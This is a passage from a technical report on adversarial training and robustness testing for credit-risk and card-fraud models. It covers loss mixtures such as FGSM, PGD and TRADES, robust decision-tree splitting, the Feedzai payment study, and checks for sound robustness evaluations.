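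Computing time makes it hard to renew the adversarial examples constantly. A ten-step PGD attack needs ten gradient calculations before each model update. *DeepTrust* (2025) reduces this time for malware detection, where each input is a 0 or a 1, by adapting a faster training method from image recognition. The method carries the accumulated alteration forward instead of always starting over.

### How the mixture changes a linear model

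In a logistic regression, the effect of the worst attack has an exact formula. The logit is a constant *b* plus the sum of each feature multiplied by its weight:

logit(*x*) = *b* + *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ

A defaulter wants the lowest possible logit and can change each mutable feature by at most ε. If a feature's weight is positive, as with the debt ratio, the best move is to lower the feature by ε. If the weight is negative, as it normally is for income, the best move is to raise it by ε. Either way, the logit falls by ε × |*w*ᵢ|. Adding up these falls gives

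logit(*x*′) = logit(*x*) − ε × (sum of |*w*ᵢ| over the mutable features).

In the small model the sum is 2 + 3 = 5. With ε = 0.1 the logit falls by 0.5, as it did under FGSM. The weight on past arrears doesn't count, because the mask rules out changing them. The adversarial loss for a defaulter is therefore

ln(1 + e^(−logit(*x*) + ε × sum)),

and it grows with every unit of weight on a feature that people can falsify.

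Suppose a second model puts half as much weight on the debt ratio and card utilisation, with the constant raised to −1.35 so that the borrower's honest logit is still 0.2. The clean loss on this record stays at 0.598, but the attack now lowers the logit by only 0.25, so the adversarial loss falls from 0.854 to 0.718 and the mixed loss from 0.649 to 0.622. Training on this record alone would therefore favour the second model. Training on all the bank's loans might not, because debt and card use help to predict default, and halving their weights leads to more mistakes about honest applicants. λ sets how much weight the mixed loss gives to each effect.

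The model can also reduce the adversarial loss by raising its risk estimates for all applicants, including honest ones. Adding 0.5 to the constant, for example, would cancel the attack exactly. Clean records of people who repaid limit this increase, which is a good reason to keep them in the mixture.

Goodfellow and colleagues derived this kind of formula for logistic regression and compared it with the L1 penalty, which adds the sum of absolute weights directly to the loss. The L1 penalty is equally strong however well the model performs. In adversarial training, the sum sits inside the loss for each record, so its effect fades when the model is already confident. An attack that lowers the logit by 0.5 raises the loss by only about 0.004 for a defaulter with a logit of 5, compared with 0.256 for the borrower above. Adversarial training therefore mostly discourages reliance on mutable features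 where a lie might change the decision.

The formula also shows why random noise is a poor substitute for an attack. If the program adds or subtracts 0.1 at random from the two mutable features, the logit changes by −0.5, −0.1, +0.1 or +0.5 with equal probability, and the average change is zero. Only one of the four combinations matches the attack. With 20 mutable features, it would be one in about a million. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network to read handwritten digits with random noise of the same size as the FGSM changes. It still misread 86.2% of FGSM examples, compared with 17.9% for a network trained on FGSM examples.

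### From equal weights to worst cases

Researchers developed these methods for images, and the main versions differ in how much clean data they keep. Goodfellow and colleagues gave the clean and adversarial losses equal weight (λ = 0.5). They say this first guess worked well enough that they felt no need to explore others. Earlier researchers had trained on mixtures too, but their attack was too slow for extensive experiments, whereas FGSM needs only one gradient calculation. Goodfellow and colleagues were also interested in accuracy on clean data, and in their first experiment the error on clean digits fell from 0.94% to 0.84%.

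Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, moved to ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, and separated two choices that λ combines. One is how many records in a batch to attack, and the other is how much each attacked record counts. If a batch has *m* records, *k* of them attacked, and each attacked record has a relative weight *r*, the loss is

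(sum of clean losses + *r* × sum of adversarial losses) / ((*m* − *k*) + *r* × *k*).

They used *m* = 32, *k* = 16 and *r* = 0.3. Half of each batch was adversarial, but those images had only 4.8 / 20.8, or 23%, of the total weight, so λ was 0.23 in the notation used here. Each adversarial image replaced its clean original in the batch.

When they trained with a single value of ε, the network resisted only alterations of that size, so they recommend drawing ε at random for each example. Training on one-step attacks also gave almost no protection against attacks with many steps. Accuracy was 73.9% under the one-step attack used in training, but 1.5% under a repeated version with the same ε.

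Kurakin and colleagues also found that a network trained and tested on FGSM examples classified altered images better than clean ones, with accuracy of up to 88.7% compared with 76.6%, an effect they call label leaking. FGSM uses the true label to decide how to alter an image, and its single step is so predictable that the network can learn to recognise the alteration and infer the label from it. The effect disappeared when they used multi-step attacks or attacks that didn't use the true label. If a credit model performs better on altered loans than on clean ones, label leaking may be the reason.

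Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, dropped the clean loss altogether. They looked for the weights θ that solve

minimise over θ: the average of [ maximum loss over all allowed alterations of *x* ].

The inner problem is to find the worst allowed version of each record, and the outer problem is to find weights that do well on those versions. In practice, PGD approximates the inner maximum, and the altered record replaces the original in every batch, as in the loop above with λ = 1.

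This version is appealing because it states a goal. If the loss is small for every allowed alteration, no allowed alteration can fool the model. But PGD might miss the worst alteration. To check this, Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from as many as 100,000 random points around the same image and found that the runs ended with very similar losses. This is good evidence that PGD comes close to the maximum loss for those networks and images, but weaker evidence for loan records, which have categorical fields and must satisfy exact formulas.

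Kurakin and colleagues tried training on many-step attacks but gained nothing from it. They suspected that much larger networks might be necessary, and Mądry and colleagues found that resisting strong attacks takes considerably more capacity than classifying clean images.

*Adversarial Logit Pairing* (2018) reports that adding the clean loss back to the PGD loss works better than solving the worst-case problem literally, because the mixture helps maintain accuracy on clean images.

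### A penalty on changed predictions

TRADES, a method that Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, introduced, asks something different of the altered record. The other versions require the model to get the altered record right. TRADES requires the model to give the altered record nearly the same prediction as the original:

loss = clean loss + β × (largest divergence between the two predictions)

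The divergence here is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are. For an original risk *p* and an altered risk *q*, it is

*p* ln(*p* / *q*) + (1 − *p*) ln((1 − *p*) / (1 − *q*)).

For the borrower whose risk falls from 55% to 43%, the divergence is 0.031. With β = 6, a common setting, the penalty is 0.187 and the total loss is 0.785.

A model can fail on an attacked record in two ways. It may already misclassify the original, or it may classify the original correctly but by so small a margin that a slight change alters the result. TRADES addresses the first problem with the clean loss and the second with the penalty. Zhang and colleagues compared the methods under a 20-step attack on CIFAR10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. TRADES with β = 6 classified 56.6% of attacked images correctly, compared with 47.0% for worst-case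 training and 45.9% for the method of Kurakin and colleagues. Its accuracy on clean images was 84.9%, slightly below the other two. With β = 1 it scored 88.6% on clean images and 49.1% under attack, better than the other two methods on both measures. *SORA* (2026), on faster adversarial training, still uses TRADES with β = 6 as one of its baselines.

The table applies each version to the example borrower, using the same ε of 0.1.

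| Version | What the model minimises | Loss for the borrower |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | Clean loss | 0.598 |
| 80/20 mixture | 0.8 × clean + 0.2 × adversarial | 0.649 |
| Kurakin and colleagues | 0.77 × clean + 0.23 × adversarial | 0.657 |
| Goodfellow and colleagues | 0.5 × clean + 0.5 × adversarial | 0.726 |
| TRADES, β = 6 | Clean + 6 × divergence | 0.785 |
| Mądry and colleagues | Adversarial loss | 0.854 |

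Zhang and colleagues note that the TRADES penalty can also draw on unlabelled records, because it doesn't use the true label. This should interest banks, which have many such records because they never find out whether the applicants they refused would have repaid.

But TRADES would need adjusting for credit. Its attack looks for the largest change in the prediction in either direction, including changes that make an applicant look riskier. For the example borrower, the worst downward change gives a divergence of 0.031 and the worst upward change gives 0.030, so the method weights them almost equally. For applicants with a low estimated risk, the upward change gives the larger divergence, and the penalty would mostly guard against people exaggerating their debts. A lender could fix this by limiting the attack to changes that lower the estimated risk.

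### What researchers use on tabular data

Most recent work on tabular data (records in rows and columns) uses some version of the basic mixture. The review *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (2025) finds that adversarial training is the most widely used defence in the field, and that researchers have also applied TRADES to tabular data.

Zeng and colleagues train a neural network for fraud and credit risk partly on examples made with CAPGD, the constraint-aware version of PGD. They use the same ε for training and testing. Given what Kurakin and colleagues found about fixed values of ε, this may favour the defence, since real applicants won't limit their lies to the size the bank trained for.

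Other researchers train on worst cases alone. In *Robustness Within a Fairness Budget*, Rivas and Frank (2026) train a logistic regression and a small neural network this way to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. They attack six numeric fields, such as age and hours worked, and leave all categorical fields unchanged. Training this way raised balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on the two classes) under attack from 64.1% to 71.9% for the logistic regression and from 62.8% to 74.2% for the network. On clean records, balanced accuracy fell by 2.4 and 0.7 percentage points, respectively. The task isn't lending, and the people in the data have no motive to lie, but the results show that even a model as simple as logistic regression can benefit.

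The same experiment shows how a stated budget can mislead. Rivas and Frank set ε to 0.3 standard deviations for training, but their attack takes ten steps of 0.01 from the original record, so, as they acknowledge, it can never move a feature by more than 0.1. The models held up fairly well against test attacks that used the full 0.3, but someone who read only ε would think the training attacks were three times as large as they were. A bank reviewing a supplier's claims should ask for the number and size of the steps as well as the budget.

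### Attacking only the defaults or the frauds

Adversarial training for images usually alters examples of every class, but in finance only defaulters and fraudsters have a motive to disguise their records. Melo and colleagues therefore attack only fraudulent payments, and Niewzwaag and colleagues aim their gradient attacks at the "fully paid" class.

A standard attack on loans that people repaid would make those applicants look riskier. Training the model to approve them anyway would use some of its capacity on a problem that doesn't exist. In a linear model, this training would also add the same penalty on the weights of mutable features for every good borrower, and make the model give up more useful information than the threat requires.

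Altering only the defaults in the training data creates a problem similar to label leaking, because any trace of the alteration reveals the label. For example, if real applicants nearly always state their income in round hundreds and the attack produces figures such as €34,217, the model can learn that an unrounded figure means default. It would look very robust in testing but fail against applicants who lied in round numbers. Rounding the altered values and varying their size would make such traces harder to find. The bank could also apply the same flattering alterations to some repaid loans and keep the label "repaid", which would be realistic because some people who overstate their income do repay.

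### Class weights and the adversarial share

Defaults and frauds are rare, so modellers often use class weights, which make an error on a rare case count for more. Zeng et al. and Niewzwaag et al. both train their models with class weights. These weights interact with the share of adversarial examples in the training data.

Suppose a bank has 1,000 past loans, of which 200 defaulted, and gives each default a weight of 4. Repaid and defaulted loans then each have a total weight of 800. The bank can bring in altered defaults by adding them or by substituting them for originals:

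| | Altered records as a share of all records | Altered records' share of the loss weight (λ) | Defaults' share of the loss weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| No altered records | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| Add an altered copy of all 200 defaults | 17% | 33% | 67% |
| Replace 100 of the defaults with altered copies | 10% | 25% | 50% |

Adding an adversarial copy of each default makes defaults count twice as much as repaid loans, so the model will tend to predict more defaults even when applicants are honest. Part of any apparent gain in robustness would come from this general tendency to predict default. Replacing records with their adversarial versions, as both Kurakin and colleagues and Melo and colleagues do, keeps the balance between the classes. A bank that prefers to add copies can keep the same balance by splitting each default's weight between the original and the copy.

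When fraud is very rare, many batches may also contain none. If 0.8% of records are fraudulent and each batch holds 32 records drawn at random, about 77% of batches contain no fraud, so the program has nothing to attack in them. The modeller then needs larger batches or a sampling method that puts some frauds in each batch.

These complications make published shares of adversarial examples hard to compare. Niewzwaag and colleagues use 20% of all training samples, while Melo and colleagues settled on 5% of the frauds. In the Melo data, 1.2% of payments are fraudulent, so if the training data have the same rate, only about six payments in 10,000 are adversarial.

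There is no standard rule for choosing the share of frauds to attack. In experiments by Melo and colleagues, attacking a larger share improved robustness faster in the early rounds, but the different shares ended with similar robustness, and larger shares reduced performance on clean data more. This suggests starting with a small share, at least for a model like theirs.

A bank could also treat λ as a forecast. If it expects one in five future defaulters to misstate their figures, and to do so about as effectively as the attack does, then a mixture with λ = 0.2 among the defaults gives the average loss it should expect on them. Few banks could estimate that rate with much confidence, and it would change as people learned what worked. Still, the risk department could debate whether the estimate is realistic, which it can't do with an arbitrary 0.5. A bank that chooses λ = 1 is in effect assuming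 that every defaulter lies in the most damaging way the budget allows.

### Generated fraud records

Banks and researchers also enlarge their training data with artificial records from generative adversarial networks (GANs), whose name causes confusion with adversarial training. A GAN trains two neural networks against each other. The generator produces artificial records, and the discriminator tries to tell them from real ones. The word "adversarial" refers to the contest between these networks, which doesn't involve applicants or fraudsters.

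The generator learns to produce records that look like those in the bank's files. Trained on past defaults, it might produce a borrower with a debt ratio of 0.6, card utilisation of 0.8 and arrears of 0.4. The small credit model already gives this borrower a default risk of 94%, so the record is another typical default and exposes no weakness. An adversarial example starts from a real default and changes it until the credit model gets it wrong, which requires using the model at every step. The generator can work without the credit model. Generated records may still help if the bank has very few frauds to learn from, and they may include some manipulation if past fraudsters manipulated their records in the same way.

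Adversarial training and artificial data can work together. In *Tabular Bench*, Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024) trained neural networks on credit, phishing, botnet, malware and hospital data, with artificial records from five generators, including the GANs WGAN, TableGAN and CTGAN. They paired each batch of real records with an equal number of artificial ones, and in adversarial training they attacked half of each. In 16 of the 20 combinations of dataset and network type, adding artificial records from at least one generator made adversarially trained networks more resistant to constrained attacks. This count excludes the malware data, where the networks already resisted the attacks.

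Artificial records without attacks gave less predictable results, with some making the networks more robust and others less so, even when clean performance was similar. On the phishing data, ordinary training with records from CTGAN or the graph-based generator GOGGLE sometimes beat adversarial training on real records alone, so generated data can provide some robustness by accident. CTGAN gave the best clean performance on every dataset. Cutmix gave the best robustness more often than any other method. It uses no generator and builds each new record by combining half the fields from each of two real records of the same class.

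## Decision trees and features computed from past transactions

Standard adversarial training uses a model's gradient to choose each alteration, and it changes the model's inputs directly. But the banks in the ECB's workshops mainly used tree-based models, which have no useful gradient. Fraud models also use inputs such as a card's payments in the past 24 hours, which a fraudster can change only indirectly, by making, delaying or resizing payments.

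Trees also learn differently from neural networks. Each training step adjusts all of a network's weights slightly, so training on a new attack can correct any part of the network. Gradient boosting adds one small tree at a time and leaves the earlier trees unchanged. A modeller can train the later trees on altered records, as Feedzai did in its study of card fraud, or change the rule the software uses to choose the thresholds in every tree.

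### Carrying a change through the features

In the Feedzai study, Melo and colleagues start from the raw fields that a fraudster can influence, such as the amount, time, card and location. The fraud system turns these fields into the features the model reads. Some features come from a single payment, such as a country taken from a phone number. Others, called profiles, add up or average many payments. A feature may also compare a payment with a profile, such as how many standard deviations the payment is from the card's weekly average.

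Melo and colleagues alter the raw fields and then update the features that depend on them. Altering those features directly would be simpler, but the result might not match any possible transaction history. For example, raising a card's 24-hour count from 5 to 12 means moving seven other payments into the window, and each move changes other counts and totals too.

In the paper's example, a card has spent 1,200 in the past hour, including one payment of 100. If the fraudster cuts that payment to 50, the hourly total falls to 1,150. The program computes the new total exactly by subtracting the difference, without adding up the hour's payments again. The table extends the example by assuming that the card made 12 payments in that hour, and adds a case in which the fraudster also switches to another stolen card.

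| Feature | Original fraud | Payment halved | Payment halved, new card |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| Card's spending in the past hour | 1,200 | 1,150 | 50 |
| Card's payments in the past hour | 12 | 12 | 1 |
| Payment's share of the hour's spending | 8.3% | 4.3% | 100% |

Halving a payment barely changes the total spent on the card in the past hour, so a model that relies on that total is hard to fool this way. But a new card has none of the suspicious transactions in its history.

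Changing the time of a payment is harder to simulate because it changes which payments fall inside each window. Recalculating every window exactly would make training very slow, so Melo and colleagues estimate the new values in two ways:

- **Large groups.** One payment hardly affects a large shop's monthly count. The program looks up the average value of the feature around the new time, for instance in one-hour bins.
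- **Small groups.** One payment matters much more to a single card's history. A regression model predicts the new value from the payment's original features and the length of the shift. Its training data are payments that the researchers shifted by between a minute and a week, with exactly recalculated profiles.

These estimates were poor for some profiles. Melo and colleagues removed those profiles from the fraud model, and its performance didn't drop significantly.

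Some fields have to change together. When the simulated fraudster switches cards, the program copies all the card fields from another card in the data, so that the issuer and the security-code result stay consistent. It also picks latitude and longitude as a pair, from areas with enough real payments.

Simonetto and colleagues point out that a fraudster may not know about the computed features. This makes an attack harder to plan but doesn't fully protect the bank, because a smaller payment or a new card changes those features even if the fraudster doesn't know about them. A bigger gap in the Feedzai method is that it searches for changes to one payment at a time. It doesn't cover a fraudster who splits a purchase into five smaller payments, which changes the profiles of all five.

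### What each change costs

Melo and colleagues interviewed fraud experts to find out which changes are hard for a fraudster to make, then gave each change a difficulty score. The scores add up to 100 when every change is at its largest.

| Change | Cost |
|---|---|
| Network details, such as the IP address | 3 |
| Location | 4 |
| Time, by up to a week | up to 18 |
| Amount, from 2% to five times the original | up to 26 |
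| New card number, other card details unchanged | 33 |
| Completely different card | 49 |

The costs apply to the raw fields because those are what the fraudster has to change. A budget of 30 points rules out a new card, while 65 points allows a completely different card and a few smaller changes.

The penalty for changing the amount or time grows with the logarithm of the change. If cutting a payment to 2% of its size carries the maximum penalty of 26 points, halving it carries about 4.6 points and multiplying it by five carries about 10.7. Even increasing a payment carries a penalty, because the fraudster may lose several cards finding out what the bank will accept.

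Under the formula for time, shifting a payment by a minute costs about 9.8 points, more than half the cost of shifting it by a week. This is odd, because a week gives the cardholder far longer to report the theft. Melo and colleagues describe their costs as illustrative, and a bank using this method should set its own.

### Finding the best attack

Without a gradient to follow, the program tries changes and checks how each one affects the model's score. Melo and colleagues compared several search methods. Random search makes many independent guesses, 500 in their comparison. Coordinate descent picks a field at random, tries a range of values, keeps the best one and moves on to another field. Greedy search tries values for every field before making each change, then picks the best. It needs more score calculations per change but is less likely to commit early to a poor choice.

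Greedy search fooled the model most often at nearly every budget. Both versions of coordinate descent, one seeking the lowest score and the other the largest improvement per point of cost, did worse than random search except at the largest budget. Random search was a surprisingly strong baseline, with success rates from about 20% to 80% depending on the budget and a jump once the budget allowed a new card.

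Time shifts made the random searches take four times as long, so Melo and colleagues left the shifts out when comparing the other methods. They included time shifts in some of the training experiments.

Random search relies only on whether the model flags the altered payment, which is close to what a fraudster learns from an approval or a refusal. Coordinate descent and greedy search use the exact fraud score, so they assume an attacker who knows much more. But even greedy search isn't guaranteed to find the best attack, so a model that resists it might still have weaknesses.

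### Adding trees in rounds

The training procedure begins with an ordinary fraud model built with LightGBM, a widely used program for gradient-boosted trees. It then repeats four steps:

1. Pick some of the frauds in the training data and search for the best attack on each within the budget. Also attack every fraud in the validation data, the set used for checking progress.
2. Replace the chosen frauds with their altered versions, still labelled as fraud.
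3. Run more rounds of boosting on the mixture, stopping when the validation results no longer improve.
4. Attack the validation frauds again, this time against the updated model, and check whether robustness is still improving.

Melo and colleagues tried attacking either after a fixed number of boosting rounds or only once boosting had converged. For the final models, they attacked 5% of the training frauds.

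### Results on 34 million payments

Melo and colleagues used data from a payment-processing network. They took every card with at least one fraud and 5% of the other cards, about 180 million payments in total. They computed the profiles on all of these payments, then kept only those made without presenting the card, mostly online. That left about 34 million payments, of which 1.2% were fraudulent. The network's real fraud rate must be much lower, because the sample leaves out 95% of the cards with no fraud.

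The data was split by time, with ten weeks for training, the next four for validation and the last six for testing. This is a fairer test than a random split, since a bank always applies its model to payments made after the ones it was trained on.

The main measure is a partial AUC, the area under the ROC curve up to a false-positive rate of 1%. After scaling, it equals the average share of frauds the model catches as the false-positive rate rises from 0 to 1%. The ordinary model scored 0.42, compared with 0.005 for random guessing, and caught 58% of frauds at a 1% false-positive rate.

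The ordinary model's score fell quickly as the attack budget grew. Moderate attacks cut it by about 30%, and the most aggressive ones reduced it to the level of random guessing. The adversarially trained models' scores fell much less under attack, but their performance on clean payments was 4 to 7% lower than the ordinary model's. This loss was largest for the models trained against the most aggressive attacks. If the percentages are relative, the clean score fell from 0.42 to between 0.39 and 0.40.

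Training with a larger budget didn't always help. Models trained with budgets of 65 and 82 were about equally robust, partly because both budgets allow the same kinds of changes. A model trained with a budget of 30 did better against small attacks than those trained with larger budgets. A bank that mostly expects fraudsters to adjust amounts and locations therefore has little reason to train against card switches as well. The pattern was similar when the attacks included time shifts, though Melo and colleagues tested only budgets of 30 and 100 for those attacks.

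The validation data understated how much adversarial training reduces clean performance. With a budget of 30 and 5% of frauds attacked, clean performance fell by only about 1% on the validation data. On the later test data, it fell by at least 4% for every adversarially trained model.

Suppose the robust model loses 4 to 7% on clean data and nothing further under moderate attack, while the ordinary model loses 30% under the same attack. By a rough calculation, the robust model then catches more fraud overall only if at least 13 to 23% of frauds come from people who evade this skilfully. The break-even point is higher if the attack also weakens the robust model. That is a lot of skilled evasion given how little evidence there is that fraudsters compute attacks, although they can switch to a new card without computing anything.

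The Feedzai study is still the most relevant one for a bank, because it combines real payments, boosted trees and computed features. But the training and test attacks came from the same kind of search with the same costs, so the results provide little evidence of how well the defence would work against an attacker with different methods. Melo and colleagues suggest testing the approach on data in which fraudsters actually changed their behaviour, which would provide much stronger evidence.

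### Problems with adding altered records

Adding altered records during boosting can make a model more vulnerable to some attacks. Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph (2015), in *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers*, trained boosted trees to tell handwritten 2s from 6s. Before each of 1,000 boosting rounds, they altered up to 28 of the 784 pixels in every training image and added the altered copies to the originals. The finished model was slightly more accurate on clean images and much harder to fool by changing a few pixels, but it was easier to fool with small changes spread over many pixels.

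Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples*, suggest this is because each new tree learns from the latest attacks, but the first trees were not trained on them and stay in the model with their weaknesses. The Feedzai method also starts with ordinary trees, so it may have the same problem. However, its results show that later trees can make up for much of the weakness, at least against attacks like those used in training.

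### Choosing splits for the worst case

Chen, Zhang and colleagues make each tree robust as they build it. Standard software builds a tree by trying many thresholds on each feature and keeping the one that best separates the classes. Their method scores each threshold as if an attacker had moved the nearby records across it.

In a simple example, three of six past borrowers defaulted, with stated incomes of €20,000, €28,000 and €29,000. The other three repaid, with stated incomes of €31,000, €40,000 and €45,000. Suppose a future defaulter could overstate their income by up to €4,000, while borrowers who repay state theirs accurately.

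A common way to score a split is Gini impurity, the chance that two random draws from the same group have different outcomes, averaged over the two groups and weighted by their size. A lower score is better. Here it is 0.5 before any split.

| Threshold | Correct if all are honest | Correct if defaulters lie | Impurity if all are honest | Worst-case impurity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| €30,000 | 6 of 6 | 4 of 6 | 0 | 0.40 |
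| €35,500 | 5 of 6 | 5 of 6 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Ordinary training sets the income threshold at €30,000, which classifies all six borrowers correctly. But the defaulters with incomes of €28,000 and €29,000 can claim €32,000 and €33,000 and be classed as good borrowers. Robust training sets the threshold at €35,500, which none of the defaulters can reach, but the model then classes the honest borrower with €31,000 as a likely default.

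The example has only two records near the threshold, so the program can check every combination of lies. With *n* such records there are 2^*n* combinations, which is more than a million for 20 records, and the program has to repeat the check for every threshold it considers. For boosted trees, Chen, Zhang and colleagues check just four cases:

- no record moves;
- all the nearby records move to the left of the threshold;
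- they all move to the right;
- those on each side swap places.

The program takes the worst of the four scores as its estimate, which is crude but fast. The researchers built this method into XGBoost, another widely used program for boosted trees.

The tests covered 11 datasets, none of them about credit or fraud. On all 11, an attacker needed larger changes to fool the robust trees than the ordinary ones. On the dataset of 2s and 6s, the smallest change that worked was on average about five times as large. Accuracy often fell slightly but sometimes seriously, as on one genetic dataset, where it dropped from 96.5% to 88.0%.

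### Different limits for different features

The simplest version of robust splitting lets every feature move by the same amount in both directions, which doesn't fit a loan applicant, who gains by raising stated income and lowering stated debts. In *Cost-Aware Robust Tree Ensembles for Security Applications*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2019) give each feature separate limits for increases and decreases, based on how hard each change is for the attacker. The limits can also depend on the record, so a modeller can assume that honest people don't alter anything, as in the income example.

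They also replace the four-case shortcut with a program that goes through the nearby records one at a time and puts each on whichever side makes the split look worse. On each of four datasets, the program found a more damaging combination than the shortcut in at least 88% of the splits they checked.

In a test on spam links posted on Twitter, evading the best model cost 10.6 times as much as evading a model with ordinary training. Models with feature-specific limits could also be more accurate, raise fewer false alarms and resist realistic attacks better than a model with one uniform limit. Wider limits generally reduced accuracy but didn't always make the model more robust. A bank would therefore need to try several settings even if it knew exactly what fraudsters can change.

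Another method, TREANT, lets the modeller describe the attacker with detailed rules, but this flexibility makes it slow, according to *Robust Optimal Classification Trees Against Adversarial Examples* (2021). GROOT, from *Efficient Training of Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples* (2020), calculates the worst-case Gini impurity quickly and has a setting that balances performance for ordinary users against robustness to attackers.

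### Robust boosted trees in 2025 and 2026

*On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees* (Gerlach, Anastacio and Hoos, 2025) compares several of these methods on six datasets. The two closest to banking are German Credit, which has 1,000 loan applicants, and IEEE-CIS, which comes from a public fraud-detection contest. The table shows median accuracy on clean records and under the worst attack within the budget. "Robust forest" and "Robust Trees" both use fast versions of the splitting method by Chen, Zhang and colleagues, the first in a random forest and the second in boosted trees. Robust Boost is a slower boosting method whose training has a provable guarantee.

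| Model | German Credit, clean | German Credit, attacked | IEEE-CIS fraud, clean | IEEE-CIS fraud, attacked | Training time, fraud data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary random forest | 73% | 70% | 77% | 10% | 0.3 s |
| Ordinary boosted trees | 69% | 66% | 76% | 3% | 2.2 s |
| GROOT forest | 70% | 69% | 77% | 76% | 2.5 s |
| Robust forest | 74% | 71% | 76% | 73% | 2.2 s |
| Robust Trees (boosted) | 73% | 70% | 74% | 41% | 3.1 s |
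| Robust Boost | 73% | 72% | 78% | 78% | 47 min |

On the fraud data, the robust forests kept nearly all their accuracy under attack and took only seconds to train. Robust Trees, the closest of these methods to what banks use, lost almost half its accuracy, and Gerlach and colleagues are unsure why it did so poorly. Robust Boost did best but took over a thousand times as long to train as ordinary boosting, on a sample of at most 10,000 payments. A bank with tens of millions of payments would need a much faster version.

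In German Credit, 700 of the 1,000 applicants are good risks, so approving all of them would be 70% accurate, about the same as most of the models. A model that gives every record the same answer is also perfectly robust, and Gerlach and colleagues warn that some models gain robustness by mostly predicting the majority class. The ordinary forest's collapse on the fraud data is surprising, because they had chosen a budget at which attacks should succeed on only about 10% of the records such a forest classifies correctly.

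Two papers on computer security differ on how well tree models withstand attack. *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (2026) retrained random forests and XGBoost models after adding altered copies equal to 25% of the training data. In one case this prevented a complete collapse, but accuracy was still only 32% under a moderate attack and 7% under the strongest. *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (2026) found that ordinary tree models for detecting network intrusions hardly needed a defence. An exact check proved that they would still catch at least 98.8% of attacks after any change within the largest budget tested. However, the paper limits which changes an attacker can make and does not establish why the trees resist them so well. A bank should therefore test its existing trees against realistic changes before adding a defence.

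Another approach changes the trees' inputs. Kireev et al. (2023), in *Transferable Adversarial Robustness for Categorical Data via Universal Robust Embeddings*, train a neural network to turn categories, such as device type, into lists of numbers that make attacks harder. Boosted trees can then use these numbers without adversarial training of their own.

There is still no standard way to make boosted trees robust, and computed features are a large part of the unsolved problem. Robust splitting lets each feature vary independently within its own range. For the card that spent 1,200 in an hour, changing the payment of 100 to anything between 2 and 500 moves the total to between 1,102 and 1,600. A modeller could give the software these ranges for that record, but the training would then guard against impossible combinations, such as a payment of 500 with an hourly total of 1,102, and might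 give up useful thresholds unnecessarily. The Feedzai method avoids such combinations by recalculating the total, but there is no guarantee that its search finds the worst attack. None of these studies combines consistent computed features with worst-case splits, so a bank that wants both would have to develop the method itself.

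## How robustness is tested

A proper test of a defended model needs an adaptive attack, meaning a new attack that the tester computes against that model. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) adds that the tester should build this attack only after the defence is complete, with full knowledge of how it works. If the bank then changes the model, even to fix a weakness the tester found, the tester needs to compute a new attack.

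The small credit model shows why a test that reuses an old alteration can mislead. In the earlier case, training on understated debts cuts the weight on the debt ratio from 2 to 0.9. If the example borrower's honest default risk is still 55%, the old alteration, which lowered the debt ratio from 0.4 to 0.25, now reduces the risk only to 51.6%. A lender with a 50% cut-off refuses the loan, and the model looks robust. But at the earlier prices, the borrower can instead spend about €105 to understate card utilisation by seven percentage points, which lowers the risk to 49.8% and gets the loan approved.

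*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) reports that other researchers quickly found most proposed defences against adversarial examples ineffective. It advises testers to assume that the attacker knows exactly how the defence works, since it may not stay secret. Few fraudsters know a bank's model that well, so such a test gives a pessimistic estimate of robustness rather than a forecast of losses.

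### Checking that the attack works

If an attack fails, either the model is robust or the search was poor. Some defences make a model's gradient useless without removing its weaknesses, a problem called gradient masking. PGD then searches in unhelpful directions and misses harmful alterations that still exist. Carlini and colleagues therefore recommend including at least one attack that doesn't use gradients. If that attack succeeds where a gradient attack with full access to the model fails, the gradient is probably misleading.

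They also warn against testing only with the attack used in training, and against padding a test with near-duplicates such as PGD and repeated FGSM. Their other checks include:

- An attack with many steps should succeed more often than an attack with one step.
- A larger perturbation budget should never make the attack less successful.
- Doubling the number of steps should make little difference. If it helps a lot, the attack stopped too early.
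- Random changes of the same size should do less damage than the attack.

The STG network from the Lending Club experiments fails the check on budgets because it caught more bad loans when the attacker could make larger changes. *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (2024) describes a clearer failure in the original evaluation of a defence called Sabre, where the model was more accurate under 100 steps of PGD than under one step of FGSM. Correcting one line of code was enough to break the defence.

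Carlini and colleagues expect any model to do no better than guessing when an attacker is allowed very large changes to the input. This doesn't fully apply to credit models when a mask limits which features the attacker can change, because the other features still hold useful information. For example, an applicant who can invent any income still has the same record of arrears, which the model can use.

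*Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022) proposes testing the attack. The researchers modify the defended model so that it certainly has adversarial examples, then run the same attack on it. If the attack finds none, its failure against the real model is not evidence of robustness. A bank could do this by making a copy of its credit model that approves anyone who gives a particular loan purpose, then checking whether the attack finds this flaw.

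When a tester uses several attacks, the fair score counts a record as lost if any of them succeeds on it. In their 2023 experiments on Lending Club data, Simonetto and colleagues attacked an adversarially trained network called VIME, which caught 65% of the bad loans before any attack. It still caught 52% under an early version of CAPGD, but only 25% under the simpler constrained PGD and 23% under the genetic search MoEvA2. When they ran all three, each on the loans where the previous ones had failed, VIME caught 15%. For the two other adversarially trained networks, the combined attack lowered the share caught by at most four percentage points more than CAPGD alone. A tester who used only CAPGD would therefore have greatly overestimated VIME's robustness, with no way to tell that this result was less accurate than the other two.

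### Scores that rise under attack

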